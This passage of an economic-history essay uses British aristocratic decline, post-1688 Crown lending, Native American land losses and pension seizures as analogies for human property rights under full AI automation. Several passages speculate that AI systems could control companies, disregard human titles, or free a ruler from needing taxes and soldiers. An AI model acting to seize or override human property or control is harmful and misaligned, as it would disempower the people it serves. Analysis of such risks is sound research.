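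Historians such as David Cannadine date the aristocracy's economic decline from this farm depression. *Trajectories of Aristocratic Wealth, 1858–2018* (2022) challenges that view with the probate records of hereditary peers, the holders of inherited titles. Peers' average wealth did not fall during the depression, either in real terms or relative to the rest of the country. Rothery found much the same among 250 lesser landowners from Devon, Hertfordshire and Lincolnshire who died between 1870 and 1935. They left an average of about £78,000, and nearly one in five left more than £100,000. Rothery attributes their resilience to investments outside farming.

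These figures show that many landowners had diversified, but they are weak evidence that the depression did little harm. Both studies measure personal wealth and leave out settled estates, so a landowner whose settled land lost half its value could still leave the same personal fortune as before. The authorities recorded both kinds of wealth from 1926, and settled property made up 82 percent of the total among the twelve landowners in Rothery's sample with both figures.

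Many families eventually sold. By the usual estimate, which some historians dispute, about 6 million acres changed hands between 1910 and 1921, and most of the gentry estates on the market went to the farmers who already rented them. In the 1920s land yielded about 3 percent a year and securities 7 to 8 percent, so a family that sold land worth £100,000 could raise its income from £3,000 to at least £7,000. But a landlord chose the tenants, decided how they could use the land and had long influenced how they voted. A family that sold protected its income but gave up its control rights and much of its local authority.

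### Families that stayed rich

Some wealthy families kept their advantage for more than a century. In *Intergenerational Wealth Mobility in England, 1858-2012*, Clark and Cummins traced 21,618 people with 634 rare surnames, such as Bazalgette and Angerstein, each held by 40 or fewer people in 1881. Using rare names let them follow groups of related people through probate records without reconstructing every family tree. The surname groups that were richest in 1858–1887 were still significantly richer than average in 1999–2012.

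They measured persistence by the elasticity of wealth between generations, which is the percentage change in children's wealth associated with a 1 percent change in their parents' wealth. The elasticity was only 0.43 to 0.50 when they linked individual fathers and children, but about 0.75 when they compared whole surname groups. They argue that the estimates differ because a father's wealth at death depends partly on luck, which he does not pass on, and partly on underlying social status, which he does. Averaging over everyone with the same surname removes most of the luck.

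The difference is large over several generations. At an elasticity of 0.45, a family with 100 times the average wealth falls to about 8 times the average after one generation and 1.2 times after four. At 0.75, it falls to 32 times after one generation and 4.3 times after four. Even at the higher elasticity, the family loses most of its relative wealth, though the great-great-grandchildren are still well above average.

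The surname evidence is less informative about landowners than it first seems. Clark and Cummins drew most of their rich surnames from Rubinstein's list of people who died between 1809 and 1839. That list counted personal assets but not land, so bankers and merchants are well represented. The method also does not separate inherited money from education, connections and well-paid careers, all of which help rich families recover from losses. Full automation would end such careers, so wealth that depended on them would be less persistent.

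### Losses in politics

Until the late 19th century, British landowners largely set their own taxes. They filled the House of Lords, which had to approve every new law, and controlled many seats in the Commons through the votes of tenants who depended on them. Secret voting from 1872 and a much wider electorate after 1884 weakened their hold on the Commons. In 1894 a Liberal government introduced an estate duty with a top rate of 8 percent.

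The decisive conflict came in 1909, when the Lords rejected a budget that raised taxes on land, high incomes and inheritances. The government won two elections in 1910, though each time it needed the support of smaller parties. It then threatened to have the king create enough new peers to outvote the existing ones. The Lords gave way and passed the Parliament Act of 1911, which allowed them to delay tax bills for only a month and most other bills for about two years.

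The table shows how the top rate of tax on inheritances changed. As an illustration, the last column gives the yearly growth that a fortune would need to recover over a 30-year generation if all of it were taxed at the top rate.

| Date | Top rate | Growth needed per year |
|---|---|---|
| 1894 | 8% | 0.3% |
| Just before 1920 | 20% | 0.7% |
| 1920 | 40% | 1.7% |
| 1941 | 65% | 3.6% |
| 1950 | 80% | 5.5% |

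The duty was a minor expense at 8 percent, but at 80 percent an heir who earned 5 percent a year and spent nothing would still have ended up poorer than the previous owner. It was a tax rather than expropriation because it followed a general rule that an elected parliament had approved, though the people who paid the top rate could no longer veto it.

Peers' fortunes shrank in the same period. Their mean wealth peaked at over £20 million in today's money in the first decades of the 20th century and later fell to about £5 million, according to The Conversation's *The British aristocracy*. *Trajectories of Aristocratic Wealth* dates the serious decline from the Second World War. Before that, new peerages for businessmen, who were much richer than the old landed peers, had kept the average up. The gap between old and new peers later disappeared, which suggests that the cause was not peculiar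 to landowners. The share of personal wealth owned by the richest 1 percent of Britons also fell, from about 70 percent before the First World War to less than 20 percent by the early 1980s.

Taxes explain only part of the fall. Between 1910 and 1950, Britain's national wealth shrank sharply relative to its income. Falling asset prices and losses on foreign investments caused about half of that decline, and low saving caused most of the rest. Some of the later decline in recorded wealth was not real. *Trajectories of Aristocratic Wealth, 1858–2018* cites an estimate that assets hidden in trusts and elsewhere account for 20 to 32 percent of the recorded fall in the richest Britons' wealth up to 1992. By the 1980s the average peer's estate was recovering, and it has since regained its Victorian level in real terms but not relative to national wealth.

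Market forces ended the landowners' dominance but left most of the great families rich. Their fortunes suffered more after they lost their veto over taxation. This evidence supports Millidge's prediction that old owners can grow richer while their share shrinks, but it also suggests that a shrinking share eventually makes owners less secure, because they have less power to resist political demands. The demands on Britain's landowners were unusually mild. Russia's nobles had no comparable time to adjust, because the Bolsheviks abolished private ownership of landed estates without compensation in 1917.

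### Where the comparison with AI fails

The successful businessmen who displaced Britain's landowners could also join the landed elite. They sent their sons to the same schools as landowners, married into landed families and, after the mid-1880s, could become peers without owning an estate. Historians disagree about how many bought land. Rubinstein found that few acquired great estates, but the historian F. M. L. Thompson objected that this finding overlooked the many who bought between 1,000 and 3,000 acres. Rothery sides with Thompson and points to Hertfordshire, where families with money from banking and the professions often owned smaller estates.

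This mixing gave both groups a reason to protect property. A manufacturer who hoped to leave a house and park to his children would not want Parliament to confiscate a duke's estate. Both groups also relied on the same courts to uphold their deeds and contracts. AI systems would have no family ties to human owners, and they would share those owners' interest in property law only if they held property themselves or depended on people who did.

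AI could also serve its owners better than industrialists served landowners. Mill owners worked for their own profit, and landowners could not make them do otherwise. If developers can build AI that reliably pursues its owner's interests, the owner could use its expertise to identify new industries and negotiate with experts on equal terms. Several of Millidge's mechanisms would then weaken. Owners would lose value mainly to people with better AI or earlier access to it, so humanity as a whole could keep nearly everything while most individual owners fell behind.

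Governments may also bar AI systems from owning anything, an option Parliament never had a serious reason to consider for industrialists. If enforced, such a ban would stop AI from accumulating wealth in its own name. The growth would go to the humans and companies that own the AI, and this would protect other shareholders only if they held stakes in those companies. The ban would not stop AI from controlling companies, because an AI manager with no shares could still decide what a company builds, how much profit it reinvests and when it pays a dividend. Shareholders' main protection would be their right to replace that manager, and they might need another AI to tell them when to do so.

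## Lenders to the English Crown after 1688

The power over taxation that Britain's landowners lost in 1911 went back to the 17th century. Parliament had won it from kings who often failed to repay their debts. In the Glorious Revolution of 1688, Parliament replaced James II with his daughter Mary and her Dutch husband, William of Orange. Lenders then lent the government far more than earlier kings had been able to borrow. This is the best-known case of a stronger party coming to honor the claims of weaker ones.

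### The Stop of the Exchequer

The first Stuart kings used threats to get loans and repaid them when it suited the Crown. In *Constitutions and Commitment* (1989), the economic historian Douglass North and the political scientist Barry Weingast describe a loan of nearly £100,000 that James I raised in 1617, for one year at 10 percent. He paid the first year's interest but refused to return the principal, which the lenders did not get back until 1628. In 1640 Charles I seized £130,000 of bullion that merchants had stored in the Tower of London.

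Charles II, who took the throne in 1660, at first had a better record. Parliament had promised him £1.2 million a year, but the taxes it assigned brought in only £800,000 to £900,000, and peacetime government cost about £1.3 million. His Treasury borrowed against taxes it had not yet collected. It gave lenders paper orders, which it registered and paid in sequence as revenue arrived. Holders could sell these orders, and London's goldsmith bankers bought them at a discount. The historian William Shaw's *Introduction* to the *Calendar of Treasury Books* (1908) traces the system's breakdown to 1669, when the Treasury began issuing orders that corresponded to no loan and charging them to taxes it had already pledged for a year or more ahead.

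In January 1672 Charles was preparing a fleet to fight the Dutch, and the bankers refused to lend him more. He suspended payment on the orders for a year and spent the incoming taxes on the navy and other services. This suspension, called the Stop of the Exchequer after the royal treasury, froze about £1.2 million, roughly a year's ordinary revenue. Shaw's *Introduction* shows that Charles only withheld taxes he had promised the bankers, although a later story claimed that he had seized cash they kept in the Exchequer. The Treasury went on repaying many private lenders, so most of the loss fell on about twenty bankers and their depositors. Two of the largest bankers, Edward Backwell and Sir Robert Vyner, went bankrupt.

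The suspension never ended. Charles began paying interest in 1675, but between 1685 and 1688 James II paid only 21 percent of what he owed. Under the new regime, Parliament at first spent the tax that funded the bankers' interest on a war with France, and payments stopped completely. The bankers sued and won in the House of Lords in 1700, but the House of Commons assigned the tax to other spending, which left nothing to pay them with. In 1701 Parliament settled by offering 3 percent interest, half the original rate, starting in 1705. It paid none of the interest missed since 1680. Moshe Milevsky's *Diary of a Default* dates the final resolution to 34 years after the default.

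### What Parliament changed

New lenders got much better protection. Parliament now had sole authority to raise taxes and could check how the Crown spent the revenue. The Stuarts had dismissed judges who ruled against them, but judges now kept their posts unless a court convicted them of a crime or both houses voted to remove them. For each long-term loan, Parliament also set aside a new tax to pay the interest, so the king could no longer decide each year whether to pay.

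In 1694 the government needed another large loan and invited the lenders to form a company, the Bank of England. They lent £1.2 million at 8 percent. The Bank managed the government's loan accounts and could not lend to the Crown without Parliament's consent. If the government stopped paying interest on its earlier debts, the Bank would have to stop payments too, and the government would have trouble using its current loan. Investors subscribed a third of the money on the first day and all of it within two weeks.

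### How limits can make a ruler richer

North and Weingast begin with the problem that any ruler who borrows money may later gain more by keeping it than by repaying it. Lenders expect this, so they charge higher interest or refuse to lend.

Suppose a lender can earn 4 percent safely, the rate at which Holland was borrowing in the 1680s, and sees a chance q that a ruler will default within a year and repay nothing. To lend to the ruler, he needs an interest rate r for which (1 − q)(1 + r) = 1.04. If q is 2 percent, the rate is about 6 percent, and if q is 20 percent, the rate is 30 percent. Before the Revolution the English Crown paid between 6 and 30 percent for small, short-term loans. A ruler who might default therefore pays higher interest even in years when he doesn't default. A tax that raises £1 million a year can cover the interest on about £7 million of debt at 14 percent, or on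 £33 million at 3 percent, so a king who could convince lenders that he would always pay could raise more than four times as much for a war from the same tax.

To convince lenders, a king needs a credible commitment, a promise they believe because breaking it would leave him worse off than keeping it. Fear of losing future loans gives him some reason to keep his promise. North and Weingast argue that this fear is least effective when lenders most need it, because a king who may lose his throne in a war cares little about his credit ten years later. In the seizure condition, a fall in the king's discount factor from 0.9 to 0.5 cuts the present value of future loans by 89 percent. The fear is also weaker when a ruler can borrow from someone else. Edward I confiscated the wealth of England's Jews once Italian merchants were lending on a larger scale, and Philip IV of France took the Templars'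 wealth in similar circumstances.

After the 1688 settlement, the king could no longer change the terms of a loan without Parliament, which represented people with wealth. This added a restraint that did not depend on his patience. William also had good reasons to accept it, because Parliament's side had already removed two kings and now gave him enough tax revenue to fight France.

North and Weingast give several reasons why Parliament did not start seizing property itself. Only the Crown could propose spending and only Parliament could grant the money, so both had to agree. The courts were independent. In 1641 Parliament had abolished the Star Chamber, the royal court that enforced the king's decrees, and dismantled much of the administration behind it. Many interests would have opposed building a replacement. The bankers' lawsuit suggests that the courts were the weakest of these protections,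 since Parliament could defeat a judgment by spending the money on something else.

### What the figures can support

North and Weingast's main evidence is the growth of government borrowing. The years of the loans in the last column differ slightly from those in the first.

| Year | Government spending, £ million | Debt, £ million | Interest rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1688 | 1.8 | 1.0 | 6–30%, short-term loans only |
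| 1695 | 6.2 | 8.4 | 8–14% (1693–94) |
| 1697 | 7.9 | 16.7 | 6.3% |
| 1710 | 9.8 | 21.4 | 6.25% (1707) |
| 1720 | 6.0 | 54.0 | 5% (1721) |
| 1740 | 6.2 | 47.4 | 3% (1739) |

Government debt rose from 2 or 3 percent of national income in 1688 to about 40 percent nine years later. The 1688 figure is probably too low, because the bankers' frozen principal alone came to about £1.3 million, but correcting it would not change the pattern. A borrower who wants much more money normally has to pay a higher interest rate, but the government's rate fell. Private finance grew too, with trading in short-dated securities rising from about £300,000 a year in the early 1690s to £11 million in the early 1710s. North and Weingast infer that private property in general had become safer.

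The economic historian Gregory Clark tested this inference with land. If owners want a 5 percent return and fear a 1 percent chance each year of losing a field, they will pay about 17 times its annual rent instead of 20. Removing the danger should raise land prices by a fifth. Clark found in 1996 that neither the Civil War nor the Glorious Revolution had affected farmland prices or returns, according to Koyama's *Political and Institutional Development in England* (2026). Sussman's *Financial Developments in London* reports that Clark also found no significant effect on the return to capital, and adds that the cost of capital in London was already declining.

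Land prices react to serious danger. Clark's *Institutions* shows that in Zele, near Ghent, they fell to less than a fifth of their earlier level during the Dutch revolt of the 1580s. England's property owners seem to have felt fairly secure long before 1688. The biggest change for them after that was higher taxes, which Parliament used partly to make lending to the Crown safer. Government spending averaged 2.2 percent of national income from 1600 to 1688 and soon exceeded 10 percent, nearly all of it for war.

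Lenders' confidence also grew slowly. Sussman and Yafeh (2006), in *Institutional reforms, financial development and sovereign debt*, found that British interest rates stayed high and volatile for four decades after the Revolution, partly because of wars, and moved with Dutch rates. Britain did not borrow more cheaply than European countries that protected property less. They concluded that financial markets do not reward institutional reforms in the short run.

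The political scientist David Stasavage argued that the delay occurred because Parliament's veto protected lenders only when enough of its members wanted the government to pay them. Landowners paid much of the tax that funded the interest, and many of their Tory representatives resented it. The rival Whigs had closer ties to London's financiers, and Stasavage linked the lasting fall in borrowing costs to their long hold on power after 1715. Koyama considers the differences between Whigs and most Tories minor. He credits the settlement mainly with creating a stable coalition of elites, which brought domestic peace.

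Evidence from the bankers' frozen debt supports North and Weingast. Li (2019), in *The Stop of the Exchequer and the Secondary Market*, calculated the debt's current yield (annual interest divided by market price), which falls when buyers trust a claim more. Once Parliament authorized payments to resume at 3 percent, the yield dropped below its level when Charles II had been paying 6 percent, and it soon approached the return on other investments. Buyers trusted Parliament's promise more than they had trusted the king's. High rates in the 1690s are also weaker evidence against the settlement than they appear, because the government was borrowing record sums during a war that might have brought James back.

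The evidence that public debt became safer after 1688 is therefore much stronger than the evidence that property in general did. Besides a constitutional rule, lenders' safety required the government to keep paying its debts for decades, under a Parliament in which its creditors had allies.

### What a self-sufficient ruler would no longer need

The Crown needed money for war, and lenders could refuse to lend it. Their wealth was hard to seize because they could bury coins or send them to Amsterdam. Parliament could refuse to approve taxes, and its supporters had defeated a king in battle. None of this would have restrained the Crown much if it could have found money and soldiers elsewhere.

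In the 1630s Charles I raised customs duties without Parliament's consent and almost balanced his budget, which would have let him rule without calling Parliament. North and Weingast think the opposition to him would probably have failed if he had also had a standing army, as the French and Spanish kings did. After the Revolution of 1688, the Declaration of Rights barred the Crown from keeping an army in peacetime without Parliament's consent.

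A ruler whose own machines produced the revenue and did the fighting would have the independence from Parliament that Charles I wanted. The machines would provide an alternative source of funds, as Italian merchants did for Edward I, so a lender's refusal would do the ruler little harm. A legislature could still vote against new taxes, but the ruler would not need them. The ruler would also depend less on supporters such as the Tories, who had kept James II in power. He fell after he alienated them, and Koyama finds that their defection was decisive.

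Military technology has weakened a legal restraint on English rulers before. The barons who forced King John to accept Magna Carta in 1215 had castles and armed followers. Koyama and colleagues found that a baron was more likely to join the revolt when rebels in his family network held more castles. By the 16th century, artillery had made castles nearly useless, great lords struggled to keep private armies, and Magna Carta appeared to be losing its importance. Parliament later recovered its influence, partly because kings still needed taxes. Full automation could remove a ruler's need for both taxes and soldiers.

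Rivalry between states might preserve some of the owners' bargaining power. Borrowing helped England defeat France, and a ruler with an equally strong rival would want as many machines as possible. But owners could withhold only machines they had not yet built, since the ruler could seize existing ones. Their bargaining power would therefore be greatest during the transition, while governments still needed private money for data centers and power plants. Any promise they won then would be more likely to last if it left other people with a veto over the use of the machines, for example by requiring a legislature's approval before automated forces could operate.

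### A patient ruler and idle owners

In *Dictatorship, Democracy, and Development* (1993), the economist Mancur Olson argued that even a ruler without a parliament has a reason to leave owners something. In his account, roving bandits take everything because another gang will take whatever they leave. A stationary bandit, who monopolizes theft in one place, does better by taking a regular share, so that people keep producing, and by protecting them from other thieves.

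Future tax revenue gives a ruler reason to leave property alone only if he expects to stay in power long enough to collect it. Suppose he can seize a workshop and sell its equipment for 100, which would close it, or leave it open and collect 10 a year in tax. Taxing it brings in 50 if he has five years left and 200 if he has twenty, so he leaves it alone only if he expects the longer reign.

The restraint also depends on how much output the owners' effort adds. Suppose output is 100 without tax and falls steadily as the tax rate t rises, and let s be the fraction that would disappear at a rate of 100 percent. The ruler's revenue is 100t(1 − st), which is highest at a rate of 1/(2s), or at 100 percent if s is one-half or less. When s is 1, output falls to 50 and the ruler takes half, leaving the owners 25. When s is 0.75, he takes two-thirds and leaves them about 17. Once s falls to one-half,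 he takes everything, even though half of output still depends on the owners.

A ruler who expects to stay in power for longer could be more dangerous to owners of fully automated assets. Suppose a machine that needs no help from its owner earns 10 a year and pays 3 in tax, and seizing it costs the ruler 50. Seizure would bring in another 7 a year. A ruler with five years left would gain only 35 and leave the machine with its owner, but one with twenty years left would gain 140 and take it.

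## Native American land titles in the United States

The United States recognized Native American land titles in hundreds of treaties, yet Native Americans lost most of their land, while settlers on neighboring land had some of the most secure property rights in the world. Unlike English lenders, who became safer partly because they had allies in Parliament, Native Americans had few allies in Congress, and most of them could not vote for most of the 19th century.

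### What a Native title was worth

In 1773 and 1775, land companies bought tracts in the Midwest from the Illinois and Piankashaw nations. The same nations later ceded the land to the United States, which sold some of it to William McIntosh. People who had inherited the companies' claims sued him, and the Supreme Court had to decide whether a private person could buy land from a tribe.

In *Johnson & Graham v. M'Intosh* (1823), Chief Justice John Marshall ruled that American courts could not recognize a private purchase of land from a tribe. He accepted that the tribes were rightful occupants with a "legal as well as just claim to retain possession". But under European custom, the nation that discovered a territory gained ultimate ownership of it, and the United States had inherited Britain's ownership. A tribe could live on and use its land but could sell it only to the government, which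 could end the tribe's right by purchase or conquest. Marshall declined to defend the justice of this rule, writing that "Conquest gives a title which the courts of the conqueror cannot deny." The decision remains good law, according to the University of Minnesota Law Library's *Johnson v. M'Intosh*.

The law professor Eric Kades, in *The Dark Side of Efficiency* (2000), argues that the single-buyer rule kept the land cheap. In his example, two speculators want two equal tracts that they can resell for $3 an acre. If neither bids against the other, each gets one tract for 2 cents an acre and makes $2.98. If both bid, the price rises to $1 and each makes $2. If only one bids, he gets both tracts and makes $4, while the other makes nothing. Each does better by bidding, whether or not the other bids, so both bid and the sellers receive $1 an acre. If the government is the only lawful buyer,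 the sellers receive 2 cents an acre.

These prices are close to the real ones. The United States usually paid less than 2 cents an acre for land east of the Mississippi and charged settlers about $2. Expenses explain little of the difference. Surveys, salaries and land commissions in Indiana cost about $90,000 up to the War of 1812, roughly what one land office took in during its first five months of sales. The rule also prevented conflicting deeds, but Kades points out that the government could have prevented them by auctioning land for the tribes and passing on the proceeds.

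### The Cherokee in Georgia

Marshall's rule still gave tribes a right to stay on their land, which the Cherokee tried to enforce in the 1830s. They had a written constitution, a newspaper and settled farms. Georgia wanted their land, where prospectors had recently found gold, and declared its own laws in force there. When the Cherokee sued, the Supreme Court refused to hear the case because a tribe was a "domestic dependent nation" and not a foreign state. In *Worcester v. Georgia* (1832), brought by a missionary whom Georgia had imprisoned for living among the Cherokee without a state license, the Court ruled that Georgia's laws had no force on Cherokee land.

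Nobody enforced the ruling. Georgia kept the missionary, Samuel Worcester, in prison until 1833 and gave Cherokee land to white citizens by lottery. President Andrew Jackson favored removing the Cherokee and took no action against the state. In 1835 a small Cherokee faction signed a treaty with federal negotiators, giving up the Cherokee Nation's eastern land for $5 million and territory in present-day Oklahoma. The principal chief, John Ross, submitted a protest with more than 15,000 names, but the Senate ratified the treaty by a single vote. In 1838 soldiers rounded up most of the remaining Cherokee, about 16,000 people, for removal to the west, and several thousand died.

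A court judgment makes seizure harder only if someone with force is willing to carry it out. Even if Jackson had enforced *Worcester*, the ruling would have protected the Cherokee from Georgia but not from the federal government. Kades reads the decision as a defense of the federal government's monopoly on dealing with tribes, and the 1835 treaty was consistent with that monopoly.

### When settlers bought and when they took

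Colonists and early American leaders usually bought land because war was expensive. In King Philip's War in the 1670s, Native forces destroyed or damaged over half the towns in Plymouth Colony, and one in twelve of its men died. George Washington advised Congress in 1783 that buying land would cost less than fighting for it.

In *Raid or Trade?*, the economists Terry Anderson and Fred McChesney (1994) explained the later turn to force by comparing the costs of fighting and bargaining. As in Umbeck's account of the gold rush, the likely result of a fight determines the terms of a peaceful deal. Suppose, for example, that a tract is worth 100 to settlers, who would win a war for it with probability p at a cost of c. Fighting is worth 100p − c to them on average, so they will pay up to 100(1 − p) + c for a peaceful sale. With an even chance of winning and a cost of 30, they will pay up to 80.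 With a 90 percent chance and a cost of 10, they will pay at most 20. If the chance stays at 90 percent but an army fights at other people's expense, c is zero for the settlers and they will pay at most 10.

Reason's *The War-Treaty Ratio* reports that treaties far outnumbered battles in each decade from 1790 to 1840. Battles outnumbered treaties over the next three decades and became much more common after the Civil War. Congress stopped making treaties with tribes in 1871. Anderson and McChesney attribute much of this change to the standing army. Settlers had previously fought for land themselves or relied on local militias, but now they could lobby Washington to send soldiers. Army officers won promotions and larger budgets through war. According to The American Conservative's *Raiding and Trading in the American West*, Anderson and McChesney also argue that bargaining with the Plains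 tribes was harder because the tribes followed bison herds and so had less clear boundaries.

In *The elasticity of force*, Scott Wood (1992) examined treaty prices and concluded that the government used its military superiority to pay less. Kades objects to a sharp distinction between raiding and trading, because American negotiators also used bribes, bluffs and threats. Under that distinction, the treaty that removed the Cherokee would count as a trade.

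Settlers also weakened tribes without fighting them. They spread disease, cleared forests and killed the game that Native people lived on. The tribes' remaining land could lose much of its value to them before anyone violated their title, which made it easier to buy. *Indigenous Nations and the Development of the U.S. Economy* (2022), by Ann Carlos, Donna Feir and Angela Redish, found that even sparse settlement nearby sped up the transfer of land, and that treaty terms worsened over time.

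### Allotment and a broken treaty

The Dawes Act of 1887 appealed to eastern reformers, who thought private farms would help Native Americans assimilate, and to western settlers, who wanted more land. It let the government divide a reservation into individual plots, called allotments, and buy the "surplus" land to sell to homesteaders. Under the original terms, the head of a household received 160 acres and a minor 40, according to FEMA's *Allotment and Attempted Assimilation Period (1871-1928)*. The government held each plot in trust for 25 years, during which the owner could use the land but needed federal approval to sell or lease it. The owner would then receive full title.

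An 1867 treaty with the United States should have let the Kiowa, Comanche and Apache refuse to sell their shared reservation, in what is now Oklahoma. It made any sale invalid unless three-quarters of the adult men signed. In 1892 federal commissioners collected 456 signatures for an agreement to divide the reservation and sell the surplus for $2 million. The surplus contained about 2.15 million acres of usable land, so the price was about 93 cents an acre.

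The government's local agent certified that there were 562 adult men, which made 456 signatures enough. The agreement gave the agent land, although Congress later removed that provision. A payment roll from early 1893 listed 639 men aged 21 or over, which left the agreement 23 signatures short. If men counted as adults from 18, it was 87 short. The tribes said interpreters had misled them about the terms, including by promising $2.50 an acre. In 1899 a council that reported 571 men present asked Congress to reject the agreement. Congress approved an amended version in 1900 without returning it to the tribes, in an act whose title mentioned only a reservation in Idaho.

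Lone Wolf, a Kiowa leader, sued to stop the sale. In *Lone Wolf v. Hitchcock* (1903), the U.S. Supreme Court did not examine the signatures or the alleged fraud. It held that neither could change the result because Congress had full authority over tribal property and could break a treaty. The Court presumed that Congress had acted in good faith and called the sale "a mere change in the form of investment". It said the tribes would have to ask Congress to correct any injury. Unlike Lone Wolf, the English bankers won their lawsuit, although Parliament then spent the money elsewhere.

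### How owners lost their plots

Native landholdings fell from 138 million acres in 1887 to 48 million in 1934, when Congress ended allotment, according to the Indian Land Tenure Foundation's *Land Tenure History*. The encyclopedia entry *Dawes General Allotment Act* puts the 1934 figure at 52 million and reports that the government allotted 118 of 213 reservations.

Sales of surplus and other undivided land account for more than half of the 90 million acres lost. The UCLA Anderson Review reports that the government allotted nearly 41 million acres to individuals. Even if those owners had lost every acre, at least 49 million acres of the loss must have come from land that no individual had received.

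Individual owners usually lost their plots after the trust ended. In 1906 the Burke Act let the Secretary of the Interior declare an owner "competent" and issue full title early, through a deed called a fee patent. Project 1492 calls it the Forced Fee Patenting Act because some owners received these deeds without asking for them. Full title made the land taxable, and local governments could seize and sell a plot if its owner lacked the cash to pay the tax. ICT News' *How US Allotment Policy Devastated Native Lands* reports that many owners quickly lost their land as a result. Others lost their land to swindlers or sold it because they needed money.

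These routes are hard to measure separately because one owner could face several at once. Someone with an unpaid tax bill might sell for a fraction of the land's value to a buyer who lied about the deed, and the land records would show an ordinary sale.

Keeping land in trust protected the owner's title but limited how the land could be used. *Property Rights without Transfer Rights* (Dippel, Frye and Leonard, 2020) used satellite images to compare neighboring plots. Plots with full title were 13 percent more likely to be developed than plots in trust and had 35 percent more land in cultivation. Local officials helped decide which plots received full title, so some of this difference may come from the land or its owners, although comparing neighbors reduces the problem. Any policy that gives people assets of their own faces a similar choice, because a ban on selling an asset helps keep owners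 from losing it but may reduce what they earn from it. A tax owed in cash is also more dangerous to owners without wages, which would be most owners under full automation.

### Why settlers' own property stayed secure

Settlers who occupied Native land protected property rights among themselves. The Independent Institute's *The Not-So-Wild, Wild West* reports that they formed land clubs before the government had surveyed an area. These clubs wrote constitutions, recorded claims, settled disputes and shunned people who broke the rules. Carlos and colleagues argue that the security of settlers' property and the insecurity of Native property developed together.

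Politics explains much of the difference. Settlers elected the legislators who made land law and sat on the juries that applied it. Many of them benefited from cheap Native land at the owners' expense, and most Native owners could neither vote nor serve on juries.

The law also kept the two kinds of title separate. When the Court held that Congress could end a tribe's right of occupancy, it did not threaten farmers with deeds from a federal land office, because their deeds depended on that power. Marshall argued that when most of a community's property originates in a claim, the claim "becomes the law of the land, and cannot be questioned". Restoring a tribe's land would have voided the deeds of everyone who had bought it since, so courts had to reject the older title to keep settlers' property secure.

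Marshall wrote that conquerors normally leave private property alone, because public opinion demands it and ignoring public opinion could threaten their power. He argued that this rule did not protect the tribes because they were warlike hunters who could not mix with the newcomers or live under their government. The Cherokee did not fit that description, since they were farmers with a constitution and a record of using American courts, but they still lost their land soon afterward.

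The seizure of Native American land suggests that taking one group's property alarms other owners only if they think they could be next. Settlers knew from their race and their deeds that they would not be. This weakens the common argument that taking property from one group endangers everyone else's. AI systems could distinguish human titles from AI titles at least as easily as settlers distinguished Native titles from their own, so they may not spare human property to avoid setting a precedent against theirs, as some people expect.

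Fraudulent purchases of Native land provoked attacks on settlers who had taken no part in them, which was one reason colonial governments restricted private deals. This danger came from retaliation rather than precedent, so it faded as the tribes lost the ability to fight.

### What surviving claims were worth

A later government paid some Native claims. In 1946 Congress created the Indian Claims Commission to hear tribes' cases over past losses. By 1978 the commission had awarded about $818 million, but it could not return land. It generally valued land at the date of loss and added no interest, so owners received nothing for a century of rising prices. Tribes that Congress had never formally recognized as owners had weaker claims. In *Tee-Hit-Ton Indians v. United States* (1955), the Supreme Court held that the Constitution did not require the government to pay them for taking land they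 had merely occupied.

In an 1868 treaty, the United States reserved the Black Hills, in what is now South Dakota, for the Sioux and agreed that any sale would require the approval of three-quarters of the adult Sioux men. After an army expedition found gold there, Congress made the Sioux's food rations conditional on giving up the Hills. Federal negotiators obtained signatures from about a tenth of the men, and Congress took the land in 1877. In *United States v. Sioux Nation* (1980), the Supreme Court ruled that the government owed compensation. It upheld an award of $17.1 million, the land's value in 1877, plus simple interest of 5 percent a year, for a total of about $105 million. With compound interest, the total would have been about $2.6 billion.

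The Sioux refused the money because they wanted the land and feared that accepting payment would end their claim to it. The government invested the award, which has grown to well over $1 billion. The decision also weakened *Lone Wolf*, because the justices no longer presumed that Congress had acted in good faith and instead asked whether it had tried to pay the full value of the land. EBSCO's *Lone Wolf v. Hitchcock* notes that the Court has not overturned the 1903 ruling but has since recognized constitutional limits on Congress's power over tribal property.

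For generations the government had collected rent and royalties for owners whose plots had stayed in trust, and it could not account for the money. Elouise Cobell, a member of the Blackfeet Nation, sued over this in 1996, and in 2009 the government agreed to settle for $3.4 billion. About $1.5 billion was for several hundred thousand individuals, an average of a few thousand dollars each, and $1.9 billion was for buying plots that inheritance had divided among many owners.

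By this time, the government could pay old claims at little cost. The Sioux award equaled about an hour and a half of federal spending in 1980, and no one had to leave their home to pay it. Native Americans had also gained political influence. Congress made all of them citizens in 1924, and many served in the Second World War. But Congress created the commission in 1946 partly because many members hoped to settle the old claims and then end the government's obligations to tribes. Courts remained reluctant to uphold claims that threatened current arrangements. In *City of Sherrill v. Oneida Indian Nation* (2005), the Supreme Court refused to exempt the Oneida from local taxes on New York land they had bought back, citing the long delay and the expectations of the people who now lived in the area.

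*McGirt v. Oklahoma* (2020) had larger effects on current residents. The Court ruled 5–4 that Congress had never abolished the Creek reservation in eastern Oklahoma, even though it had allotted the land more than a century earlier. Oklahoma's highest criminal court soon applied the same reasoning to the Cherokee and several other nations, whose reservations together cover about 40 percent of the state. The decision moved the prosecution of Native defendants there from state courts to federal and tribal courts. Carlos and colleagues distinguish ownership of land from sovereignty, the power to make and enforce laws over it. *McGirt* restored only some sovereignty and returned no land.

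The Supreme Court narrowed the gain from *McGirt* in *Oklahoma v. Castro-Huerta* (2022), which allowed the state to prosecute non-Native people for crimes against Native people on reservations. Even *McGirt* relied on *Lone Wolf*. The majority accepted that Congress had the power to break its promise to the Creek and found only that it had never clearly done so.

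## Private pension savings taken over by Argentina, Hungary and Poland

Between 2008 and 2014, the governments of Argentina, Hungary and Poland took over most of the money in private retirement accounts, even though there were millions of savers and, unlike most Native Americans when laws took their land, they could vote. Each government used ordinary legislation, which parliament passed within about three months of the announcement. The governments promised savers a larger state pension in exchange, so what savers lost depends on how much that promise is worth.

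### How a compulsory account works

In the 1990s all three countries split each worker's pension contributions between payments to current retirees and a privately managed investment fund. Poland's Constitutional Tribunal described the Polish version in *Wyrok z dnia 4 listopada 2015 r* (2015). The state social insurance agency, ZUS, collected 19.52 percent of pay and at first passed 7.3 percentage points of it to the worker's fund. The fund's manager took a fee and credited the worker with units. A worker with 1,000 of a fund's 1 million units had a claim on a thousandth of its net assets.

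Everyone born after 1968 had to join a fund. Workers could pick one, and ZUS, Poland's social insurance institution, assigned one at random to those who did not. Members could not choose the investments or withdraw money before retirement, though a divorcing spouse or an heir could receive part of an account.

The fund was a separate legal person and held the shares and bonds itself, so members owned units in the fund but no particular share or bond. Argentina's 1993 pension law gave savers a stronger claim on paper by declaring that a fund's assets belonged to its members, but the government still took those assets fifteen years later.

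### The three takeovers

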